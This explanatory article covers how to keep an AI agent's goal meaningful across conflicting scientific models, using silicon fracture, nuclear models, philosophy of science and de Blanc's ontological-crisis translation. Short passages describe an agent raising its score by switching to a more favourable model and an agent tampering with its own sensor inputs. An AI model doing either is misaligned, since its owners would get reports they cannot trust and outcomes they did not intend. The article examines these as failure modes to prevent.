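# Specifying values across incompatible scientific models

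## What does it take for one goal to hold across conflicting models?

Specifying values across incompatible scientific models means giving an agent one goal that keeps its meaning when the agent uses descriptions of the world that contradict one another. The agent here is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and acts, though any planner who relied on more than one science would face the same problem. Someone states the goal in the terms of one description, but the agent also reasons with others because no single description can predict everything it needs to. Each time the agent switches descriptions, the words of the goal may refer to nothing, or to more than one thing.

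A model here is a simplified description of part of the world that people use to predict and explain that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls that part the model's target system, and its examples of models range from the Bohr model of the atom to a scale model of a bridge. Every model has an ontology, the kinds of objects, states and quantities that exist according to the model. Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of reality in general, as Pärnpuu points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), but the narrower sense from computer science is the useful one here.

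A utility function assigns each possible state or outcome a number for how good it is. Because it needs a set of states to apply to, it always belongs to some ontology. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which opened this subject in AI, therefore treats a goal as a utility function on the states of the agent's own ontology. A verdict is the result of describing one outcome in one model and applying the goal to that description. It may be a number, or just "met" or "not met". A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its predictions can be trusted to a stated accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because a model that is good to ten per cent may be useless to someone who needs one per cent.

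### One instruction in three models

Suppose someone tells an AI to "keep this silicon part from cracking". *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon* (Bernstein, 2004) sets out which physical description suits which distance from the tip of a crack. Among the few hundred atoms at the tip, bonds break and reform, so one needs quantum mechanics to describe the electrons. Somewhat further out, the bonds stretch without breaking, and it may be enough to treat the atoms as particles that push and pull on one another. Further out still, individual atoms no longer matter, and one can use continuum mechanics.

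Continuum mechanics treats silicon as a smooth substance with a stress and a strain at every point. A crack is a new surface in that substance, and the standard condition for its growth, the Griffith criterion, is an energy balance. Stretching the part stores energy throughout its bulk. An advancing crack releases some of that energy, but creating the new surface uses energy. If *G* is the energy released per unit area of advance, and γ is the energy of a unit area of surface, the crack can grow once *G* reaches 2γ (twice, because a crack has two faces). For silicon, 2γ is about 2 to 3 joules per square metre. In this model, the instruction means "let no new surface form". But even this model doesn't naturally give rise to a mechanism for the material to break, as Abraham, Broughton and colleagues observed in *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation* (1998), because lengths in a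 continuum can shrink to zero and nothing in it has the size of an atom.

In an atomic model the part is a lattice of silicon atoms, each bonded to four neighbours, and a formula called an empirical potential gives the forces between them. A crack is a set of broken bonds. *A general-purpose atomic cluster expansion interatomic potential for niobium* (2026) describes how a crack grows in brittle crystals in general, with the bonds at its very tip breaking under load. For a large crack, the atomic and continuum descriptions agree well. About eight bonds cross each square nanometre of the plane along which silicon splits most readily, so a crack of one square micrometre is about eight million broken bonds. For very small defects, the two descriptions disagree. One missing atom leaves four broken bonds, but an engineer would not call that a crack. An agent that took "no broken bonds" literally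 would have to reject practically every piece of silicon.

The quantum model contains nuclei, electrons and the forces between them. Matta (2026), in *The Great Chicken-and-Egg of Chemistry*, stresses that the Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for the total energy, has terms for kinetic energy and electrical interaction but no term for a bond. Chemists solve for the quantum state, find the arrangement of nuclei at which the energy is stationary, and only then read bonds off the result. When two silicon atoms move apart, the electron density between them thins out gradually, and there is no particular moment when the bond stops existing. Bond order is a number for how strongly two atoms are bonded, but *Quantum Entanglement in Carbon-Carbon, Carbon-Phosphorus and Silicon-Silicon Bonds* (2014) reports that it does not correspond unambiguously to any quantum observable, which is why chemists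 have several competing measures of it. The agent therefore needs a measure and a cut-off, and the instruction includes neither. The goal still has meaning in quantum terms, and Matta himself regards bonding as a powerful concept that organises and predicts chemical behaviour, but the rule for applying that concept has to come from outside the quantum equations.

### Four kinds of conflict

Different kinds of mismatch need different treatment. Pärnpuu argued that carrying goals between ontologies involves several problems of unequal difficulty, and separated changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. Models that an agent uses side by side require a slightly different division, into four kinds.

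A conflict of detail arises when one model leaves out what another includes. For example, a continuum model has a single strain where an atomic model has the positions of a million atoms.

Two models have a conflict of assumption when they attribute contradictory properties to the same thing. For instance, the liquid-drop model treats the atomic nucleus as a drop of charged fluid, while the shell model works from the properties of the nucleus's individual protons and neutrons.

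In a conflict of classification, the models sort or count the same situation differently. Matta's example is the flat form of biphenyl, a molecule of two linked carbon rings. Chemists traditionally say that certain neighbouring hydrogen atoms in it repel each other, whereas one analysis of the electron density shows paths of bonding between them.

In a conflict of prediction, models disagree about what will happen. *Multiscale Simulations of Brittle Fracture and the Quantum-Mechanical Nature of Bonding* (2001) found brittle fracture in silicon at realistic loads when the crack tip was modeled with quantum mechanics. With empirical potentials alone, the simulations produced only ductile fracture, in which the material deforms and the crack blunts, and only at much higher loads.

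For an agent with a goal, these conflicts differ in what it would take to settle them. Experiment can settle a conflict of prediction. Bernstein reports that in the first simulations to couple the three descriptions, driving a crack through silicon took between 8 and 130 joules per square metre, against a measured value of about 2.5. Those simulations were wrong, and later ones improved on them. *ACEpotentials.jl* (2023) describes a machine-learned potential with which silicon fractures very close to the Griffith load, and notes that earlier potentials commonly overstated the lattice's resistance to cracking. No measurement could settle the conflict over the hydrogen atoms in biphenyl, because two chemists might agree on the electron density at every point of the molecule and still report different numbers of bonds.

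A conflict of detail is often harmless. If the finer model's states group neatly into those of the coarser one, the two can be connected by a translation map, a rule that takes states of one model to states, or probabilities of states, of another. The only danger then is that the goal depends on something the grouping discards. Conflicts of assumption are harder to resolve, because both models may predict well and neither has to be abandoned. A pair of models can have several of these conflicts at once. Continuum and atomic models of silicon differ in assumption as well as detail, since only the continuum model treats silicon as infinitely divisible.

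### Two simpler problems

The problem is easy to confuse with model uncertainty, in which one of several models is correct and the agent does not know which. There the textbook procedure is to give each model a probability and to rank actions by the weighted sum

*p*₁*U*₁ + *p*₂*U*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U*ᵢ is the expected utility of the action if model *i* is correct and the probabilities add up to one. De Blanc keeps this uncertainty apart from uncertainty about which state the world is in, given a model. But the procedure presupposes that exactly one of the models is correct. Nobody who knows that silicon consists of atoms can give the continuum model any probability of being correct in that sense, and so its verdict would drop out of the sum altogether, even though it is the right tool for a part one centimetre across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses the general question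 of how anyone can have a positive degree of belief in a strongly idealised model. One might reply that *p*ᵢ should stand for the probability that model *i* is accurate enough for the purpose. Several models can be accurate enough at once, however, or none of them, so these numbers need not add up to one, and the weighted sum loses its original justification.

The other neighbouring problem is replacing one ontology with another. In de Blanc's set-up, an agent has a utility function defined on an old ontology and comes to believe that a new one is more accurate. Translating the function may be hard, but once the agent has done so, it can forget the old ontology. In the silicon example, the agent has to keep all its models, because the quantum model is too slow to simulate the part's whole life. Bernstein gives a rough calculation: if an accurate quantum treatment of the crack tip takes 100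 seconds of computing for each femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) of simulated time, a week of computing covers six picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The part presumably has to last for years. So the agent goes back to the continuum model for the part as a whole, the atomic model where stress concentrates, and the quantum model where bonds are about to fail, perhaps many times in one plan.

An agent with unlimited computing power could use the quantum model for everything, and would then have no second model to conflict with it. No actual agent has unlimited computing power, and one that did would still have to work out what "cracking" means for electrons and nuclei, because the person who gave the instruction was talking about a part, not a wavefunction.

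### Three tests

Take any outcome, such as the state of the part after a year of use. Let *s*ᵢ be its description in model *i*, and *V*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) the verdict on it in that model. Three requirements for a solution seem reasonable.

Coverage requires that the goal can be evaluated in every model the agent uses. The silicon instruction fails this test in the quantum model until someone adds a measure of bonding and a cut-off. The test is very weak on its own, because a rule that returned "not cracked" for every quantum state would pass it.

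Agreement requires that *V*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) and *V*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ) match, within a tolerance fixed beforehand, wherever both models apply. A single missing atom lies outside the continuum model's domain of validity, so a difference there between the bond count and the surface count is not a failure of agreement, although someone still has to decide which verdict to use. A crack one micrometre long lies well inside both domains, so a difference there would show that the goal has two meanings. Agreement concerns verdicts on the same outcome. Two models can both classify a split part as a failure but make different predictions about whether a given load will split it. Resolving that difference requires better physics, and the goal may not be at fault. Agreement also does not prove that the goal is the right one. If the owner of the part also minds scratches, and no model's version of the goal includes them,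 the verdicts can match and the owner will still be unhappy.

The third test, no gain from switching, is that the agent must not be able to improve its score just by changing the model it uses to evaluate a plan. Suppose a silicon part has a small flaw and is under a load that would release 5 joules per square metre if the flaw grew. The Griffith criterion and measurements both show that the crack can grow, but in the early coupled simulations no crack grew below 8 joules per square metre. An agent free to choose the plan and the model together could switch to those simulations and report that the part is safe, although the part itself had not changed. The test still allows the agent to change models in response to new evidence about their accuracy, and such evidence should change its verdicts, but a better score is not evidence of accuracy. Agreement between the models would make this test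 redundant only if they all applied everywhere and predicted the same things, which they do not.

This problem also arises without AI. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, describes a trading unit at the bank JPMorgan Chase that exceeded its limit on "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day, for four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January the unit changed to a new model, and the figure appeared to fall by half. The bank soon discovered that the unit had not implemented the new model properly and returned to the old one. The trades went on to lose more than $6.2 billion, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs to US bank regulators. In late February, another of the bank's models had put the possible annual loss at $6.3 billion, but a senior risk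 manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The change of model does not fully explain the loss, since the staff also disregarded several other limits and warnings. But the third test should rule out a drop in reported risk like the one on 30 January.

### Agents with many scientific tools

AI agents already operate the software for each of the three descriptions of silicon. *AgenticMM* (2026) gives each material in a study its own agent to run the whole sequence of quantum calculations. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) automates simulations of moving atoms, and *AutoMOOSE* (2026) automates phase-field simulation, a continuum method that represents boundaries as smooth transitions. Single systems are also starting to combine these tools. *ALKEMIE Agent* (2026) describes plans to add phase-field and finite-element methods to its materials design platform, and calls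 the propagation of errors from the quantum scale to the continuum a critical open issue.

An agent with the full set might handle the silicon instruction by screening thousands of designs in a continuum model, passing the promising ones to an atomic model and checking a handful with quantum calculations. The meaning of "cracking" would change at each hand-over. A search through thousands of designs also tends to select those for which some model's error is favourable, even if the agent isn't trying to game its score. AgenticMM can send unresolved scientific questions to the human researcher, which is a sensible safeguard, but this only helps with mismatches that one of the agents has noticed.

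## Does science really leave us with models that contradict each other?

One could object that the models of silicon do not contradict each other. Everyone agrees that silicon consists of nuclei and electrons, and the atomic and continuum models are convenient approximations to that. The atomic nucleus is a harder case. Since the mid-twentieth century, physicists have used two models of it whose assumptions about the same particles seem incompatible. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a dense fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, while the shell model treats those particles as moving almost independently. Philosophers disagree about what follows, and their answers affect whether we should wait for one final description of the world before specifying a goal or write the goal for several descriptions.

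### Lead-208 as a drop

A nucleus consists of *Z* protons and *N* neutrons, together called nucleons, and *A* is their total number. Its binding energy *B* is the energy one would need to pull it apart into separate nucleons. The liquid-drop model leads to a formula for *B*. In millions of electronvolts (MeV), with one standard set of coefficients that physicists obtained by fitting measured data, it is

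*B* = 15.75 *A* − 17.8 *A*^(2/3) − 0.711 *Z*²/*A*^(1/3) − 23.7 (*N* − *Z*)²/*A* + δ.

The first term is proportional to the volume. The nuclear force has a short range, so each nucleon attracts only its near neighbours and adds a fixed amount of energy, much as each gram of water takes the same heat to boil away. (If every nucleon attracted every other, the energy would grow roughly as *A*².) The second term corrects for the surface, where nucleons have fewer neighbours. The radius grows as *A*^(1/3), so the surface area grows as *A*^(2/3). The third term accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons, which acts across the whole nucleus.

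The last two terms have no counterpart in an ordinary liquid. Quantum mechanics forbids two identical nucleons from occupying the same state (the Pauli principle), so surplus neutrons must go into higher-energy states, and the fourth term accounts for this extra energy. The small term δ reflects the tendency of nucleons of one kind to form pairs. It is +11.18/√*A* when *Z* and *N* are both even, −11.18/√*A* when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

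Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, which gives:

| Term | Contribution for lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Volume | +3276.0 |
| Surface | −624.9 |
| Electrical repulsion | −806.9 |
| Neutron surplus | −220.6 |
| Pairing | +0.8 |
| Calculated total | 1624.4 |
| Measured value | 1636.4 |

The formula is off by 12 MeV, or about 0.7 per cent, which is impressive for five terms you can work out by hand. The US National Academies also credit the model with useful qualitative pictures of nuclear vibrations and of fission, in which a nucleus stretches and splits as a liquid drop can. But removing a neutron from lead-208 takes less than 12 MeV, so the error is large for some purposes.

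### Lead-208 as filled shells

Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons, or any of these numbers of neutrons. Physicists call these the magic numbers, and lead-208 has two of them, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Removing a neutron takes 7.4 MeV from lead-208 but only 3.9 MeV from lead-209. The liquid-drop formula gives 6.9 and 5.2 MeV, a decrease only half as large as the measured one, and most of it comes from the pairing term. Every other term varies smoothly with the number of nucleons, so the formula can't make 126 special.

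FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the magic numbers step by step. In the model, each nucleon moves in an average potential, a kind of bowl that represents the combined pull of all the others. The simplest choice is a bowl in which the inward force is proportional to distance from the centre. Quantum mechanics then allows only certain energy levels, and the lowest three hold up to 2, 6 and 12 nucleons of each kind. Filling them in turn gives totals of 2, 8 and 20, the first three magic numbers.

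The fourth level holds 20 more, which would make the next total 40, but the observed number is 28. No reasonable change in the shape of the bowl fixes this. Maria Goeppert Mayer in the United States, and independently Hans Jensen and co-workers in Germany, found that a nucleon's energy must also depend on how its spin lines up with its orbital motion. This splits a group of 14 states in the fourth level into 8 with lower energy and 6 with higher energy, and 20 plus 8 is 28. Similar splittings produce 50, 82 and 126. Physicists adjust the strength of the effect to fit measured levels, so this model is partly empirical too.

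The shell model also predicts properties that have no counterpart in a liquid drop. A filled shell has no net angular momentum, so if one neutron is missing from a filled shell, the gap should determine the angular momentum of the nucleus. In *Nuclear Models*, a 1969 survey for physicists, Inglis compared such predictions with measurements for nuclei one nucleon away from a magic number, including lead-207, and found excellent agreement. The model did worse on quadrupole moments, which measure how far a nucleus's electric charge departs from a sphere. The calculated values were often systematically too small, because a large distortion requires several nucleons moving together.

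The assumptions behind these successes look incompatible. In a liquid, neighbours constantly push and pull on each molecule, which cannot travel far before colliding with another. In the shell model, a nucleon orbits through a nucleus packed with other nucleons and hardly collides at all. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering text, physicists long believed that such a model could not work. An atom has a nucleus at its centre to hold the electrons in orbit, but in a nucleus only the nucleons themselves can provide the potential.

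### Does it help to call the models perspectives?

Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science, used the atomic nucleus to argue that conflicts between models are a serious problem. *Perspectivism in Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difficulty for scientific realists, who hold that a model's success is evidence that it is at least roughly true. Physicists have over two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible, and many are successful at something. If success were evidence of truth, the nucleus would have incompatible properties, which nothing can have.

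Perspectivists hope to avoid this result. Ronald Giere, who brought the view into the philosophy of science in 2006, started from an analogy with vision. What someone sees depends on the eye as well as the object, and other animals' eyes respond to different wavelengths. Scientific instruments are also selective. A CAT scan of a brain shows its structure, while a PET scan shows its activity. Giere extended the idea to models and held that a claim can be true only within a perspective. The nucleus is a fluid from the liquid-drop perspective and a set of orbiting particles from the shell perspective.

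Morrison replied that the nucleus differs from the brain. A brain can have both a structure and a pattern of activity, so two scans can each show part of the truth. But physicists know that the nucleus obeys quantum mechanics, so it cannot be a classical drop from any perspective. The only thing in the liquid-drop model's favor is that it gives good predictions. Accepting it on those grounds is instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction and need not describe anything, and Morrison called perspectivism a "re-branded version" of that view.

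The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument assumes the nucleus has definite properties whichever model one uses, which Giere would probably not accept. But the liquid-drop formula is 12 MeV out for lead-208, and it is hard to say what the formula is wrong about unless lead-208 has a binding energy independently of it. Giere would answer that scientists only ever compare models with other models, including models of their data. Then someone has to explain why scientists should trust the model of the data over the liquid-drop model, and the obvious explanation is that the model of the data is closer to the facts.

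Later perspectivists mostly avoid claiming that perspectives shape the facts. Massimi and McCoy, introducing the collection *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), describe its case studies as concerned with a plurality of explanations and aims, without suggesting that scientists construct the facts. This view is easier to believe, but it leaves more unresolved. If there is one set of facts about the nucleus, we still need to know which parts of each model are right about it.

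Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, shares some of Morrison's worries but argues that the models contradict each other only given two hidden premises. One is that a model represents its target by matching it feature for feature, and the other is that the matched features are essential properties, which make the model's claims true. Given both premises, models of the nucleus conflict because a nucleus cannot be essentially a drop and essentially a bunch of quarks. Massimi rejects both. A child's model of a bridge may match the real bridge feature for feature without being a scientific model, so scientific representation must involve more than matching. As an alternative, Massimi describes models that scientists use to explore what might exist. The examples come from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where physicists use such models to search for particles that nobody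 has detected. Ruling out a range of possibilities counts as progress even if none of the models turns out to describe anything.

This seems right about searches for new particles, but it fits the nucleus poorly. People use the liquid-drop formula to calculate the energies of actual nuclei, not to explore whether nuclei might exist, so we still have to ask what the formula gets right. In a 2022 book, Massimi defends realism about phenomena rather than about theories or unobservable entities, and treats models as blueprints for making inferences. On that view, one can be a realist about the stability of lead-208 without being a realist about drops.

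Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, defends realism against strong forms of perspectivism. He proposes that successful models often describe dispositions, or how a thing behaves under given conditions. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt, and nobody concludes that solubility depends on one's perspective. Likewise, a nucleus might be disposed both to deform like a drop during fission and to give up its 127th neutron easily. These dispositions are compatible, and both are plain facts about the nucleus. The proposal works well for behaviour, but the two models still contradict each other about whether the nucleons inside the nucleus collide all the time or hardly ever.

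### Which statements actually conflict?

Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, suggests that whether a theory is inconsistent is a bad question, because philosophers cannot agree on what belongs to the theory. "Theory" may be as flexible as "acid", which has several legitimate definitions, only some of which include water. Vickers would rather isolate the particular statements that conflict and find out how scientists use them. Scientists will have to change something if they regard all of the statements as serious candidates for the truth, but probably not if the statements are only idealisations.

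For lead-208, the method shows that the outright contradictions are all between statements that nobody holds to be true. "The nucleus is a classical fluid" is an idealisation that no physicist believes. "Nucleons do not interact" is another idealisation, and it serves a practical purpose. According to EBSCO's account of the shell model, without it one would have to consider the interaction between every pair of nucleons. Physicists do believe that nucleons exert strong forces on one another, and that the nucleons in a nucleus behave to a good approximation as if they moved independently. These two beliefs are surprising together but consistent, because strong forces need not lead to frequent collisions.

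An agent that reasons with the models still has to be careful, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration* (Bueno, 2017) illustrates the danger with the early calculus. Its users treated a tiny quantity ε as nonzero so they could divide by it, and later as zero so they could drop it. The derivatives came out right. But if ε is zero, then 1 × ε = 2 × ε, and dividing both sides by ε gives 1 = 2. The method was safe only as long as people restricted how they used it.

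Bueno separates strategies that preserve consistency from those that tolerate inconsistency. One can preserve consistency by compartmentalising, giving each theory its own domain with no overlap, or by keeping a single domain and discarding the conflicting information. To tolerate inconsistency, one adopts a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The most radical version, dialetheism, accepts that some contradictions are true.

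Physicists deal with conflicting models of the nucleus more by discarding information than by confining each model to its own compartment. They keep the liquid-drop formula for energies but drop the claim that the nucleus is a fluid, and they often add a shell correction to the formula. The obvious compartments would be fission for the liquid drop and angular momentum for the shell model, but the models' domains overlap, because both have consequences for how hard it is to remove a neutron from lead-209. None of this requires a new logic. Vickers reached a similar conclusion about several historical cases, in a passage that Bueno quotes, although Šešelja (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration*, notes that others have disputed it.

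### One final description or many?

If the contradictions lie only in the idealisations, a better theory might remove them, as monists expect. Šešelja adopts an earlier definition of monism, which holds that science aims at a single complete account of the natural world based on one set of fundamental principles, that the world allows such an account, and that there are methods that would lead to it. On this view, scientists should judge their methods and theories largely by whether they bring that account closer.

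Modest pluralists give up the single set of principles but keep the demand for consistency. Philip Kitcher allows that different interests call for different theories, and treats a conflict between them as a reason for further research. In the meantime, scientists may pursue two incompatible theories at once, because nobody knows which will succeed. Šešelja stresses that thinking a theory worth pursuing differs from accepting it as settled knowledge. A conflict that is harmless while two theories are under investigation would be a defect in what scientists finally accept.

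Radical pluralists do not assume that the conflicts will go away. Helen Longino allows that equally defensible background assumptions may lead to "irreconcilable, even non-mutually-consistent, representations" of the same phenomenon. Nancy Cartwright, in a passage that Vickers quotes, considers it a mistake to ask which of several models is right, since "no single model serves all purposes best". Hasok Chang understands knowledge as serving practical action and sees value in maintaining several lines of inquiry. Bueno adds that quantum field theory and paediatrics share no goals, methods or theories, and that one can group them under one heading only by ignoring most of their content.

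Some of this is compatible with monism, since a monist can agree that physicists and paediatricians need different methods, and that a quick formula is sometimes more useful than an accurate one. The relevant disagreement is about whether some deeper account explains why both models work, which we can check for the nucleus.

### Calculating nuclei from the forces

Physicists developed the nuclear models partly because, as *Introduction To Nuclear And Particle Physics* explains, they had no fundamental understanding of the nuclear force. They also lacked computing power. When Inglis wrote in 1969, shell-model calculations could handle about four nucleons outside the filled shells, and Inglis thought nuclei were too complicated for anyone ever to know all about them.

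Physicists can now calculate the properties of heavy nuclei from the forces between individual nucleons. In 2022 Baishan Hu and colleagues did this for lead-208. They compared about a billion candidate versions of the force with data on much lighter nuclei, kept 34, and used those to predict that the neutrons in lead-208 extend 0.14 to 0.20 femtometres beyond the protons at its surface (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). In 2025 Zhonghao Sun and colleagues used the same forces to calculate both the binding energies of neon isotopes and the much smaller energies of their rotation. Rotation is a collective motion of many nucleons, a kind of motion that the simple shell model had trouble with. Neither calculation covered fission.

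Work of this sort explains the two models more than it replaces them. The volume term in the liquid-drop formula corresponds to the energy per nucleon in "infinite nuclear matter", an imaginary, uncharged nucleus so large that it has no surface. Physicists can calculate that energy from the forces between nucleons. The surface term follows from the short range of the force. So the formula works because it depends on how the force adds up over many neighbours, which is much the same whether or not the nucleons move like molecules in a liquid.

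The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering text explains the success of the shell model with a thought experiment. If nothing acted on the nucleons except a wall that kept them inside the nucleus, all their energy would be kinetic, and the permitted levels would form shells. The real forces could change this motion drastically only by mixing in many of the unoccupied higher levels, which would add a great deal of kinetic energy. The binding energy is too small by comparison to allow that, so the shells largely remain. Many calculations from the underlying forces rely on this by starting with nucleons in independent orbits and then adding the effects of their interactions.

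The monist therefore has a good case. One set of forces, together with quantum mechanics, explains why both models succeed, and nothing suggests that the nucleus itself has contradictory properties. Morrison's complaint about perspectivism also looks justified, since physicists reconciled the models by working out how they are related, and calling them "perspectives" contributed nothing to that. Batterman (2014), in *The inconsistency of physics (with a capital "p")*, argues more generally that viewing physics as a logically inconsistent collection of theories is too crude, because the mathematical relations between the theories are much subtler than that.

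But the case doesn't show that physicists are close to a final description. The forces in these calculations contain constants that physicists fit to experiments, and protons and neutrons are themselves made of quarks. It also isn't certain that every pair of successful models has an explanation of this kind. Nuclear physicists were lucky to have one set of particles and one basic theory that everyone accepted, and there may be nothing comparable to connect, say, two models of an economy.

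### Should a goal wait?

Suppose someone tells an AI system to use only lead isotopes that bind their neutrons firmly, meaning that removing one takes at least 4.5 MeV. Lead-209 passes in the liquid-drop model, which predicts 5.2 MeV, but it fails in reality because the actual figure is 3.9 MeV. This is a conflict of prediction, and a measurement settles it. If the instruction had been to use only isotopes with filled neutron shells, the AI system could not have applied it in the liquid-drop model, because that model has no shells.

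An instrumentalist would conclude that goals should refer to things one can measure. Massimi's realism about phenomena supports the same conclusion, and so does Chakravartty's view, since the energy at which a nucleus gives up a neutron is a disposition it has whichever model the agent uses. This is sound advice where it applies, but many goals concern things that have no agreed measurement. Giere's perspectivism would leave the owner of the goal with a harder task. If verdicts are true only within a perspective, someone has to specify which perspective counts, or the agent may choose the one in which lead-209 passes. A radical pluralist would advise including a rule for handling disagreements in the goal from the start, because some disagreements may be permanent.

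Even if monism is true, it is unreasonable to treat every goal as provisional until science reaches its final ontology, and then translate it once. Nobody knows when the final ontology will arrive, and the agent has to act before then. It might also change less than expected. Physicists have had a theory of quarks and the forces between them since the 1970s, and they still use the shell model. Massimi mentions the familiar reason that a quark model, however fundamental, is not much help to someone who studies how nuclei form in stars. A final theory also might not contain the terms of the goal, just as the quantum equations for silicon contain no term for a bond.

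Still, an agent can take something useful from monism before physics is complete. When two models with conflicting assumptions both succeed, it helps to find out why, because the reason often shows where each model will fail. An agent that understood why lead-208 has filled shells would know not to trust the liquid-drop model's figure for the next neutron.

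## Can a goal written for one model be translated into another?

Someone could write a goal in the best model available, without waiting for a final description of the world, and have the agent translate the goal whenever it adopts another model. De Blanc proposed a procedure for this translation, which is needed when an agent finds a better ontology in which its goal may not mean anything. De Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis. An agent whose goal referred only to its own sensory inputs could avoid such crises, but it might achieve that goal better by tampering with the inputs than by changing the world. Translation keeps the goal about the world, though how well it works depends on the goal. De Blanc's example is small enough to check by hand.

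### A map from new states to old ones

The procedure applies to finite-state models. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Another matrix, *A*, holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models can have different numbers of states, but they must have the same actions and sensor readings, because those belong to the agent's body rather than its theory of the world.

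Suppose *U* is a utility function on the old states. The translation map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility of a state *s* is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

*U*ₙₑᵥ(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*).

Mathematicians write the translated goal as *U*∘φ. The map φ runs from the new model to the old one because the agent now describes outcomes in the new model, but the original goal is defined only for states in the old one. The agent therefore has to translate each outcome back before rating it.

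To find φ, de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest to making the two models copies of each other. The search also produces a map from old states to new ones, labelled φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold with the models swapped, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

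De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* it is *D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they are the same and large when *q* gives little probability to something that *p* makes likely. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. If 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

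(The published formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, but then the matrices would not fit together, and de Blanc's description in words matches the version above.)

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc chose this asymmetric measure. An asymmetric measure may suit the comparison because each model's own prediction counts as the truth and the translated prediction is the approximation. But de Blanc does not argue for the choice in the paper, and a different measure could produce a different φ and so a different goal. Another reader thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because the choice of ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a way to start discussion of the subject.

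### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search that starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

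| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how the agent translates one of the new cells. The new ends correspond to the old ends, and new cells 2 and 4 correspond to old cells 2 and 3. The middle cell has no counterpart because no cell in the old corridor was two steps from both ends, so φ splits it about evenly.

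If the goal was to be at the right end, *U* = (0, 0, 0, 1) and *U*∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the translation preserves the goal. This is the only goal that de Blanc considers. If the goal was instead to be in the second cell, *U* = (0, 1, 0, 0), and the same matrix turns this into (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The second cell is still the best, but the middle cell now about half satisfies the goal.

This changes what the agent does. It cannot stand still except at the ends, so the best it can do is step out of the second cell and back in. In the old model, it averaged 0.5 per time step whether it stepped left or right. In the new model, stepping left still averages 0.5, but stepping right averages about 0.75 because the middle cell earns half the reward. The agent therefore now prefers to step right, although its owner never expressed a preference between the two neighbours.

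The old second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the longer corridor those descriptions pick out different cells. The 0.503 comes from how the cells behave when the agent moves, so it is not a hedge based on how likely the owner was to have meant each one. It would be the same if the owner had cared about the second cell for some reason that the models leave out, such as a draught in the middle of the corridor.

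The translated predictions are also rather poor. Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, which takes it to new cell 3. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates its position to old cell 2, predicts a move to old cell 3, and translates the result back. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283, so the translated prediction is probably wrong. No pair of maps could avoid all such errors, because the old model's four states cannot distinguish all five states of the new model.

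### Diamonds and warmth

Each corridor model at least describes a world made of cells. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, posed a harder problem, the diamond maximiser, which is to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. The goal looks precise because one can count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

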